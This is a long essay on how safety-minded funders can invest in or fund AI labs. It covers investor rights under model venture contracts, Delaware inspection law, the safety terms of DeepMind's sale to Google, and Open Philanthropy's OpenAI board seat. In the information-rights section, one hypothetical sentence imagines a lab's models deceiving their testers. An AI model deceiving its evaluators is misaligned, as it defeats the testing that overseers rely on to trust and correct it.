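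Roth Tran first assumes that the investment does not affect the harmful activity, and later relaxes that assumption. It is fairly safe for tobacco shares bought on the stock market, because the buyer pays another shareholder and the company receives nothing, though a higher share price may make it cheaper for the company to borrow. It fails for new shares in a young AI lab, because the money goes directly into building AI. A donor who wants to hedge can usually avoid this problem by buying existing shares in listed chip makers or technology companies. Mission hedging is therefore a reason to own assets whose value rises with AI, but only a weak reason to join a lab's funding round.

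In the example, each dollar in the AI share produces 1.375 units more than a dollar in the broad fund, so a $50 million investment produces an extra 68.75 million units. If the investment adds $5 million to the lab's capital, it is worthwhile as long as each added dollar does less harm than $13.75 of safety research could undo in the slow case. If there is only a 50% chance that another investor would otherwise have supplied the money, the limit falls to $2.75. Nobody knows how much harm each added dollar really does, but an investor who is confident of being replaced can reach a very different decision from one who is not, because the limit depends so heavily on the chance of replacement.

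Roth Tran does not recommend the strategy to everyone. "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations," she told the American Economic Association. A university, for example, has no particular mission to stop climate change, so it would gain little by hedging with oil shares and might reasonably sell them to show disapproval.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who proposed a form of digital money before bitcoin, has written about the risks of AI for many years. Anthropic invited him to invest in its first funding round, and he declined. He later estimated that the investment would have returned 350 times the money.

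Dai did not want to suggest that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited investment from a number of people in the communities most worried about AI, and he suspected it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also wanted to avoid activities he thought made a catastrophe more likely, and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

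Tallinn had some of these doubts when he invested. According to Semafor, he was pleased that a lab focused on safety would exist but also thought, "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone move faster. One of his critics argued in 2025 that worried investors should have worked together to keep another such company from getting started. Tallinn replied that it would have started anyway. The critic acknowledged that people who had opposed Anthropic from the outset would have had less influence on its founders and none of the profits.

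Tallinn's reply works better for one investor than for a group. Suppose five worried people each invest $10 million in a lab, and each is sure that the other four would replace his money if he withdrew. Each can truthfully say that his own money makes no difference, but if all five refuse and no commercial fund steps in, the lab is $50 million short. Tallinn accepted a version of this criticism as fair from the viewpoint of functional decision theory, under which a person should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons the same way.

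Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, did not accept that the theory applied here. He thought people's motives and judgement differ so much that one person's choice is tied to the choices of very few others, perhaps only near copies of that person. He had based his refusal on common-sense ethics and ordinary reasoning about cause and effect. But a small group of investors who know one another can agree to refuse without relying on an unusual decision theory. Such an agreement would have worked against Anthropic only if there were too few commercial funds waiting to replace their money, and by Tallinn's own account there were enough.

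Tallinn largely agreed with Dai about endorsement. The worry had made him hesitate, and around the time of the investment he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had persuaded him in 2009 that AI was dangerous, and with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. He still could not see that the world would obviously have been better if he had refused, though he allowed that a difference might yet appear. The critic suggested that investors with doubts about a company should publish them before investing, so that engineers could read them before applying for jobs and outsiders could hold the managers to account. Tallinn answered that he could hardly remember having such doubts about any company outside AI. The proposal seems a good one for AI labs, because the investor would lose little except perhaps the founders' goodwill, and publishing the doubts would weaken the endorsement that Dai was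 trying to avoid.

Bias from owning shares is harder to check. Tallinn and Moskovitz have called for AI development to slow down or stop while they or their charities held Anthropic shares, so ownership has not kept them from criticising the industry. They may still judge Anthropic more kindly than its rivals because they know its founders and chose to back them. An investor cannot easily tell whether he would hold the same opinion without the shares. Declining them, as Dai did, is the surest way to avoid that doubt.

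Investors also do not know whether their choice is good or bad overall. Tallinn said this uncertainty "sucks" and that the advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly discuss it. He believes most technology investors dismiss the dangers of AI partly because they are so used to assuming that startups do more good than harm.

The same uncertainty applies to the research that the profits pay for. The $13.75 limit in the hedging example depends on every grant doing good. If 70% of the money does as much good as expected and the other 30% does equal harm, the average benefit is 40% of what was expected, and the limit falls to $5.50. Dai thought the problem was at least this serious. He had often regretted his past attempts to direct money to other people's projects, and suspected that their combined effect might have been harmful. He wrote that he could have justified investing in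 Anthropic only if he had clearly beneficial uses for the profits, and that he did not regret turning it down.

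## Negotiating the rights that come with a stake

An investor, like a donor to a university, should settle the terms before paying. Many US startups begin with free contract templates from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for venture investors. NVCA (2025) announced new versions of five of these templates in October 2025. The two sides can change the templates as they like, so an AI lab's contracts may differ from them. But the templates show what founders and their lawyers expect, and an investor worried about AI safety who wants further rights has to ask for them.

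### Information rights

The weakest right is to receive the company's accounts. Under NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), only a "major investor", one with at least an agreed number of shares, gets them regularly. The company sends annual accounts within 180 days of the end of its financial year and quarterly ones within 45 days. It also sends its annual budget and a count of all its shares, which investors can use to work out what percentage they own. Smaller investors can ask for the share count once a quarter.

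Major investors may also visit the company's premises, examine its books and question its officers, but information rights do not let them block any of the company's decisions. The company can refuse to show them anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. An investor might therefore see from the budget that a lab plans to double its spending on computing power, but the lab could easily refuse to share the results of a safety test.

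The model agreement forbids investors to disclose confidential information to outsiders, such as a newspaper, or to use it for anything except monitoring the investment and making decisions about it. They may share it with their lawyers and accountants, or with a possible buyer of their shares who accepts the same terms. They may also answer a subpoena if they promptly tell the company. On a strict reading, an investor who learned that a lab's models were deceiving their testers could not use that knowledge to choose which safety research to fund.

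A company can also stop sharing information with an investor who counts as a competitor, which could affect a funder with stakes in several labs. The model definition of a competitor exempts an investment fund that owns less than 20% of a rival, but only if the fund has no right to choose any of the rival's directors. A fund that negotiates a board seat at one lab could therefore lose its information rights at another.

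All these rights end immediately before the company lists on the stock market. If Anthropic's early investors had the standard terms, they lost their information rights in November 2026 and now get the same published accounts as everyone else.

### Inspecting records under Delaware law

Most large US startups are incorporated in Delaware, whose law also gives shareholders a right to inspect some of a company's records. Delaware's courts used to let them read emails if the formal board papers were not enough, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2025). Amendments that took effect in March 2025 narrowed this right to a fixed list of documents.

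In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the list of records a shareholder can inspect includes minutes of board meetings, papers directors received in connection with their decisions, and three years of annual accounts, but not emails between engineers. The list would cover safety test results only if someone had given them to the board for a decision. To see anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

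The shareholder also needs a proper purpose, one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Fear of human extinction might not qualify, but a suspicion that the directors had ignored a danger that could ruin the company would have a better chance. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the test as a low bar and reports that Delaware's Supreme Court revived a shareholder's claim in July 2025 after a lower court had dismissed it. Even a successful shareholder may have to keep the documents confidential, and the company can black out unrelated passages.

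Early investors often give up this right. In the NVCA agreement, they waive it until the company lists. An Anthropic investor who signed such a waiver would have regained the right in November 2026, just as the contractual rights ended. A worried investor should ask the company to delete the waiver, because outsiders know least about a company in the years before it lists.

### The observer's chair

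Under the NVCA's wording, a board observer can attend every board meeting and receive all the papers that the directors receive, not only the accounts. Wolf (2019), in *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers*, says observers can typically join the discussion. They can argue for delaying a new model but cannot block it, and they must keep what they learn confidential.

The company can also ask an observer to leave the room if the observer's presence would probably reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information, put the company at a competitive disadvantage, or weaken its right to keep its lawyers' advice secret. It can exclude the observer from discussion of a subject on which the observer or the investor may have a conflict of interest. A lab could use several of these reasons to exclude an observer from a discussion of an unreleased model, so an investor who mainly wants to keep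 track of safety should try to negotiate an exception for test results and release decisions.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews some investments for national security risks. A foreign investor's right to appoint a board observer can make an investment subject to this review, even if the investor has no control over the company. The NVCA notes that foreign investors often deal with this by agreeing not to have an observer. Tallinn, who is Estonian, would probably have to consider the same problem.

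Observers usually owe the company no duty of loyalty. A US appeals court examined their position after the collapse of Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which sold traditional medicines made in China. The company offered 3 million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its listing documents did not disclose that its operating business had defaulted on a loan and lost a court case over it, or that the Chinese government had frozen the business's assets. A bank auctioned those assets, the share price plummeted, and shareholders sued.

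The people they sued included two observers chosen by the investment bank that had arranged the listing. US law makes directors liable for false statements in listing documents, even without proof that they meant to deceive, and extends this liability to people "performing similar functions". In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Judge Hardiman (2019) held that the observers did not perform similar functions, because they could not vote, they were aligned with the bank, and their appointments would end automatically without shareholders being able to vote them out.

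The listing documents had warned that the observers might "significantly influence" the board. Hardiman replied that a respected outside analyst might do so too without being considered a director. Judge Cowen dissented because he thought the word "similar" covered more than the majority allowed.

The ruling concerns only this one kind of liability, and Wolf warned afterwards that the legal status of observers was still unsettled. But it suggests an advantage for a worried funder, since an observer can openly argue for what the funder wants, while a director has to consider the company's interests.

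### A director's seat

Under NVCA's model *Voting Agreement* (2025), a named investor chooses one director. The other shareholders who sign it agree to vote for that person and not to remove them unless the investor asks, although the parties can make an exception for misconduct. In the model's example, the investors choose one director and the ordinary shareholders choose two, one of them the chief executive. These three may agree on an independent fourth. The investors' director then has one vote in four and cannot block anything the other three support.

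Delaware law lets directors examine any company records for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and a company that objects has to prove that the purpose is improper. Those records include emails and test results that a shareholder would struggle to get. None of the weaker rights gives an investor's representative as strong a claim to see a lab's safety tests.

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so a director chosen by Tallinn could not vote to close a profitable lab just because Tallinn feared it. At a public benefit corporation, the director could give more weight to public safety.

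Directors also have to keep the company's secrets. A director who loses an argument about safety can vote against the decision, ask for the minutes to record the objection, and resign. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect minutes, so a shareholder might later be able to read the objection.

### How a stake shrinks

The right to choose a director usually lasts only while the investor keeps a minimum holding. The NVCA offers two versions of this clause, one setting a minimum number of shares and the other a minimum percentage of the company. A growing company issues many new shares, which can push an investor below a minimum percentage even if they haven't sold any of their own.

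Suppose an investor owns 5% of a lab, which then sells shares to other people in five funding rounds. Each time, the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged total, so the investor keeps 90% of the previous percentage:

5% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.95%

The investor has 4.05% after the second round and 3.65% after the third. If the contract sets a minimum of 4%, the investor loses the right to a board seat in the third round without having sold a single share. A minimum number of shares would have protected the seat. (If the new shares were 10% of the old total each time, the investor would end up with 3.10%.)

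Now suppose the founders receive a special share that carries half of all the votes. The other shares split the remaining half, so the investor has 2.95% × 0.5, or about 1.5%, of the vote. If the special share carries no extra claim on profits, the investor is still entitled to about 2.95% of them.

An investor can avoid dilution by buying more shares. The NVCA agreement gives major investors 20 days to buy their proportion of each new issue. In practice, companies often negotiate who gets the shares and investors waive the right, but the right still gives them something to bargain with. An investor who owned 5% of Anthropic would have needed $3.25 billion to use such a right in full in the company's $65 billion round in May 2026.

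A new funding round can also change the contracts. The NVCA's documents include wording that lets existing investors with enough shares replace an old agreement with a new one. A small early investor should therefore insist that nobody can remove their observer or director without their consent.

### Vetoes

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which are repaid before the founders' shares and often come with vetoes. Under NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter, the company needs the preferred shareholders' consent before it sells itself, closes down, changes the charter to their disadvantage, or issues new shares that rank equally with theirs. It also needs their consent to pay dividends, take on large debts or change the number of directors.

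Nothing on the list concerns the company's products. An investor worried about safety would have to add an item, such as the release of any model that fails an agreed safety test. The lab would then have to tell the investor about such a model to get consent, but the investor would have to keep the information confidential.

The preferred shareholders normally exercise these vetoes as a group. Larkfield, the invented AI company, first sold 250,000 shares to a worried funder and then 1,250,000 to a second investor. If both bought preferred shares and a majority decides, the funder controlled the veto alone until the second sale. After that, the second investor held five sixths of the preferred shares and could give the group's approval without the funder. The funder could have avoided this by negotiating a separate vote for the shares sold in the first round.

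Some clauses require the consent of the director whom the investors chose. This is weaker than requiring a shareholder vote, because the director still has duties to the company. Shareholders, by contrast, can generally use a veto in their own economic interest, according to the NVCA's notes.

A veto is also worth little if a court will not enforce it. In 2010 a Delaware court refused to cancel promissory notes that a company had issued without a preferred shareholder's required consent. The court held that the shareholder could receive money instead, and that cancelling the notes might bankrupt the company. Lawyers have since added wording that makes any action taken without the required consent void from the outset, and Delaware courts have enforced similar wording in other agreements.

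Compensation would not help an investor who was trying to prevent a catastrophe. Even the stronger wording has limits at an AI lab, because a court can cancel a share issue but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. So the investor also needs notice of each release early enough to ask a court to stop it.

### A clause in the charter

The strongest protection is a rule in the company's charter, its founding legal document. The charter binds the company and everybody who later buys its shares, while a contract binds only the people who sign it. A company that breaks a contract may only have to pay damages, but if it breaks its charter, the investor can argue that the action was invalid.

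A charter could require an independent committee to approve each new model. It can also set out who chooses the directors. Anthropic's, for example, lets a trust with no financial interest elect most of the board. Delaware charters are public, so the investor can discuss these rules openly and journalists can check whether the company obeys them. But requiring the committee's approval doesn't give the investor a right to see its papers.

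The directors, together with the holders of a majority of the votes, can usually change a charter, so the investor needs a separate veto over changes to the rule. The veto should also cover mergers, because in 2019 a Delaware court found that preferred shareholders' vetoes did not apply when a merger turned their shares into ordinary shares of a new parent company.

A sale can cause the same problem. Many investors sign a "drag-along" clause, which requires them to support a sale if enough other shareholders, and sometimes the board, have approved it. The buyer can then write a new charter, which is why DeepMind's founders sought an ethics board when they sold the company to Google. A stock market listing also normally turns preferred shares into ordinary ones, which ends the investors' vetoes unless the company has agreed to keep them.

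### What regulators found in the largest stakes

Large technology companies have obtained more than the standard rights. A January 2025 staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, according to the FTC, and each was also developing its own AI models.

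The FTC reported that the investments gave the cloud companies rights to be consulted, some control over the labs, and exclusive rights to certain business. Its staff thought the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and found that the cloud companies received sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. A lab using the standard contract could refuse to give such information to an ordinary investor.

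The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives only the staff's views and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the report's significance was still uncertain because the Trump administration had taken office since its publication.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships. It can review a deal as a merger when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, or moves from material influence to control in practice. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not moved from that to control, so it could not investigate further. Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, warned that the decision concerned only the authority's powers and did not clear the partnership,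 according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* points out that important parts of the partnership changed during the 15-month inquiry, so the CMA was judging a different arrangement from the one it had started with.

The authority had already closed its inquiries into Anthropic's two partners, Google and Amazon, in the autumn of 2024. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It did not have to decide whether Amazon had, because Anthropic's UK sales and the combined market share of Amazon and Anthropic were too small for a merger review.

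Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, and said that OpenAI's new board had made enough progress for an observer to be unnecessary. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI.

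Microsoft could evidently influence OpenAI without its observer seat on the board, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power. A philanthropist who buys 1% of a lab has no comparable leverage, so their influence depends much more on the wording of the contract.

### Access without shares

Several groups can examine or question a lab without being early investors. The table shows their position in 2026.

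| Form of access | What they see | What they can stop | What they can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | The model itself, sometimes with its safeguards removed | Nothing, where the testing is voluntary | Some results; they keep security details secret |
| Contracts with outside evaluators | The models and documents the lab agrees to share | Nothing | Whatever the contract allows, often after the lab has checked the text |
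| Legal disclosure duties | The public sees safety policies and some test results; regulators also receive reports of serious incidents | European regulators can fine a lab or ask it to withdraw a model | The published documents, but not everything the regulators receive |
| Proposals by shareholders of listed companies | Public filings and the company's reply | Usually nothing, because the vote is advisory | Everything, including the result of the vote |

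Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The main disclosure duties come from the European Union's AI Act and a California law that took effect in January 2026. Both laws apply to every large developer within their scope, including labs that would never sell shares to an investor concerned about safety.

Shareholders still need only a small holding to submit a proposal, though US regulators tightened the rules in 2020. They must have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or $2,000 for three years. An investor who first bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares at the listing in November 2026 would have to wait until November 2027 to submit a proposal. It could ask the company to publish its safety tests, and refusing after a large vote in favour would embarrass the directors.

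Testers and evaluators can examine the model itself, while an investor with standard information rights may see only accounts and a budget. A funder with $1 million might learn more about a lab's dangers by paying for an independent evaluation than by buying shares, provided the lab cooperates and the evaluator is free to publish. But a lab can usually stop working with an evaluator when the contract ends, whereas a director can ask a court to make the company open its records.

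## Attaching safety conditions to a sale: DeepMind

An investor's contractual rights usually end when someone buys the whole company. After that, the only protection against a dangerous lab is whatever the sellers got the buyer to promise. Google promised an ethics board before it bought DeepMind in January 2014, and there is now more than a decade of evidence on how well Google kept that promise.

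### The early investors

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference on such systems, because Peter Thiel funded it and Hassabis wanted a minute alone with him. He spoke there that August. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

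Thiel did not invest out of caution about AI. A year earlier he had told the same conference that his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. He also had doubts about investing in Britain. According to *Book Review*, a Substack article, Sebastian Mallaby reports in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, that Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia.

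Jaan Tallinn's investment fund missed the first round but joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Companies House, the British register of companies, lists him as a director from 23 December 2011. Legg and Suleyman joined the board the same day. Hassabis was already on it, as was Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the investment firm Founders Fund, so the founders had three of the five votes. After Bart Swanson, an executive, joined in June 2013, the founders had three of six. As a director, Tallinn could read board papers and question the founders about their plans. But even with the support of Nosek and Swanson, he could only have tied with the founders in a vote.

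Musk had bought his shares to keep an eye on AI's progress, but they did not give him early warning of the sale. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Musk heard about it only at the end of that year, according to an extract in Time from Walter Isaacson's biography of him.

### The rival bids

Musk distrusted Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then-chief executive, who he thought was careless about the dangers of AI. He and Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spoke to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." They failed to stop the sale, even though its opponents held shares in DeepMind and Nosek still had a vote on its board.

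Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook also wanted the company. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, Google paid $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million, about 21%. Earlier reports put the price between $500 million and $600 million. If Tallinn's fund still held 1% and all the shares ranked equally, it received about $6.5 million of the $650 million.

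Hassabis was in a good position to set terms because he did not have to sell. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Tallinn told The Guardian in 2017 that, as far as he knew, Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind chose it partly because it promised "a neutral ethics and safety board". He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations. Tallinn was a director until the day the sale went through, but his board seat had not given him a part in settling its safety terms.

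### What the founders obtained

The founders, not the investors, won the conditions. Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, an article on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book. Tallinn may have encouraged the founders to ask for it, but there is no evidence that he or any other investor negotiated it.

Outsiders knew very little about the board at first. In 2014, Popular Science wrote in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* that it had "no idea" what the condition meant.

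Hodson gave the first detailed account five years later. A person familiar with the sale told him that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. If DeepMind created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over alone. Another source said all three founders sat on this board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

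Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. DeepMind kept its London headquarters and considerable freedom to choose its own research.

### The board that Google would not name

According to Isaacson, Page at first agreed to a "safety council" that included Musk. It met once, at Musk's company SpaceX, and attendees included Page, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman. This was probably the ethics board that Google had promised, but Isaacson and Hodson describe its membership differently, so there may have been two bodies.

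The meeting took place in the summer of 2015, when Page and Musk were still friends. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places Page among the guests at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley that July. Later that year Musk helped recruit Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, for the new OpenAI. Musk recalled in Fortune (2023) that Page felt betrayed and refused to see him after that. The quarrel may explain why the council never met again, but Google also had a commercial reason not to share DeepMind's plans with the founder of a competitor.

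In January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its AlphaGo program had beaten a professional Go player, The Guardian asked Hassabis about the ethics board. He said that it had convened and was "progressing very well", that its discussions were confidential, and that its main purpose for now was to educate its members. The board had already held its last meeting by then, if Isaacson is right and there was only one body.

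A year later DeepMind still would not name the board's members. A spokesperson said it was important to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that they needed time to learn about the field. Nick Bostrom defended the silence, saying that the board dealt with long-term questions and that doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. He could not think of another small company that had obtained such a promise from a large buyer. The delay might have been reasonable if the board had then started work, but nobody has published a decision by the board.

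DeepMind ran a more open experiment in its health division, which built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The division's Independent Review Panel first met in June 2016. DeepMind published the members' names, did not pay them, and left them free to criticise the company in public. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that members who could speak openly provided "more radical governance" than directors bound by confidentiality.

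The panel could not keep the division independent because its members had no vote on who owned it. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google's new health business would absorb the division, and gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and Google could not use the data for its other products. The panel's freedom to speak may have helped protect patients' data.

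### The talks about independence

DeepMind's managers also spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. They suggested making DeepMind a partly independent company, and also suggested a legal form that non-profit groups use. The founders argued that no single company should control such powerful AI, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

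Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This was not the neutral board that Tallinn had understood the 2014 promise to mean.

According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Google had little to gain commercially from giving up control of DeepMind, because it had paid more than $500 million for the company and was still covering its losses. In 2017 DeepMind charged other companies in the Google group £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone, and lost £282 million overall. Hassabis could have walked away from a sale in 2013, but by 2021 he could not have paid his researchers without Google.

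The talks also cast doubt on whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the founders secure control of AGI. If it had, they would have had much less reason to spend years asking for a new structure. But they may also have wanted protection for their work before AGI, which the agreement did not cover.

### The merger and the weapons pledge

In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind, and Google said it would speed up progress. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby that spring. He became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, so in one sense he gained power. But the unit's Gemini models came from both teams, and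 it became hard to say which technology the 2014 conditions still covered.

In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed this pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, defended the new policy in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims including national security.

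In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch called the restrictions in the contract "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned over the deal in June. Some of the London staff had begun trying to form a union in May. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, and said it would negotiate in good faith.

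The 2018 pledge was a policy that Google could change at any time, so removing it broke no contract. Hassabis, however, described the 2014 military condition as a term of the sale. The Pentagon deal is hard to reconcile with that condition if Gemini counts as DeepMind's technology. Google has not said publicly whether it considers the condition still in force.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power to California. Google denied this, and a spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy, and that Hassabis would stay in London. In his memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he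 felt AGI was "close at hand". He had been the main negotiator of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which was meant for that moment.

### What the stakes bought

Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000% return, getting back about 51 times what they had put in. Tallinn spent 25 months on the board of a leading lab when few outsiders took AGI seriously, and what he learned there may have helped him decide what to fund afterwards. Musk's stake also gave him a way to get to know Hassabis, who took his call when Musk tried to stop the sale.

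This access depended on owning shares or sitting on the board. Google bought all the shares. Tallinn, Nosek and Swanson resigned as directors on 24 January 2014, according to Companies House, and the three founders left the board the same day. A lawyer at Google's headquarters, a company director in Dublin and a London solicitor replaced them. This is routine when a large company buys a small one, and Hassabis continued to run the lab. But the sole shareholder of a British company can replace its directors at any time, so from that day Google could decide what DeepMind did as a legal entity, including whether it sued anybody.

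That made the safety terms very hard to enforce. If only DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent company, and Google's appointees would have had to approve the lawsuit. The founders could have sued if they had also signed as individuals. But they worked for Google, and a source told Hodson that Google had made them wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

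The former investors had even less chance of enforcing Google's promises. English law generally lets outsiders enforce a contract only if it says they can or was meant to benefit them. Google had also paid them in full for their shares, so they would have struggled to prove a loss in court. Journalists and the public could not check whether Google was keeping its promises, because they had never seen the contract.

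Google had not interfered much with DeepMind by 2019, according to Hodson, and Facebook might have given the founders less freedom. However, they probably owed this freedom more to Google's need to keep Hassabis and his researchers than to the contract. Hassabis could threaten at any time to leave and take staff with him. This threat weakened as rival labs hired his researchers and as Google came to want products more urgently than discoveries.

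### Terms that might have held

A seller who wants stronger terms needs somebody outside the buyer's control to enforce them. For example, DeepMind's shareholders could have given an independent charity one special share, with the right to appoint a director and to veto military contracts and any transfer of technology out of the company. A British company normally can't change the rights attached to a class of shares without the consent of the holders of that class, so Google could have bought every other share and still been unable to cancel the veto.

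The charity would also have needed its own money. If the sellers had set aside 2% of the $650 million, it would have had $13 million. Drawing 4% of that a year would have given it $520,000, enough to pay for a few staff and some legal advice. A long court case against Google, though, would have used up part of the capital.

The conditions should take effect at a point both sides can recognise. Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI, so Google could have built very powerful systems and said the agreement did not yet apply. A contract could instead name tests, or a level of spending on computing power, and let the charity's own experts check the results. It should also cover every model that uses the company's code, data or research, whichever team builds it. Otherwise a merger like the one in 2023 can leave the conditions attached to a company that no longer makes anything important.

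Google would probably have paid less for a company with such a share. Suppose it had cut its offer by $150 million, to $500 million. Hassabis would have lost about $31 million and Tallinn's fund $1.5 million, and they would have had to persuade the other shareholders to accept a 23% cut too. Thiel, who wanted AGI sooner, would have had little reason to agree. An investor worried about AI safety could have helped most here, by voting for the lower offer or compensating the shareholders who objected.

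Even with a veto, the charity could not have made Google pay for research. If it had blocked too much, Google could have stopped covering DeepMind's losses, offered DeepMind's researchers jobs at Google Brain, and built its most powerful models there.

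## Getting a board seat with a grant: OpenAI

DeepMind's early backers lost their influence when Google bought their shares. Nobody can buy out a non-profit this way, so a funder with a board seat might hope to keep the seat longer. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for its head, Holden Karnofsky, with its March 2017 grant of $30 million over three years.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

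OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement, with general support for the whole lab and a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than anything the money paid for, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

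Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations trying to build AI that would transform society, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Safety researchers inside such a lab could work on the most advanced systems, and their presence would make safety research more respectable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and that forecast has held up well. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it preferred being able to react to events over committing to one line of research.

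Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had at first promised to spread AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought a lab might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI had said it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

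The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading labs, so at least two of those advisers had a reason to favour that conclusion. Open Philanthropy also consulted other labs and safety organisations, and the judgement was correct.

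### What OpenAI got in return

Some people thought the seat was a bargain, because $30 million was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). If the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, he argued, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He expected newcomers to the field to take it as an endorsement when deciding where to work or give.

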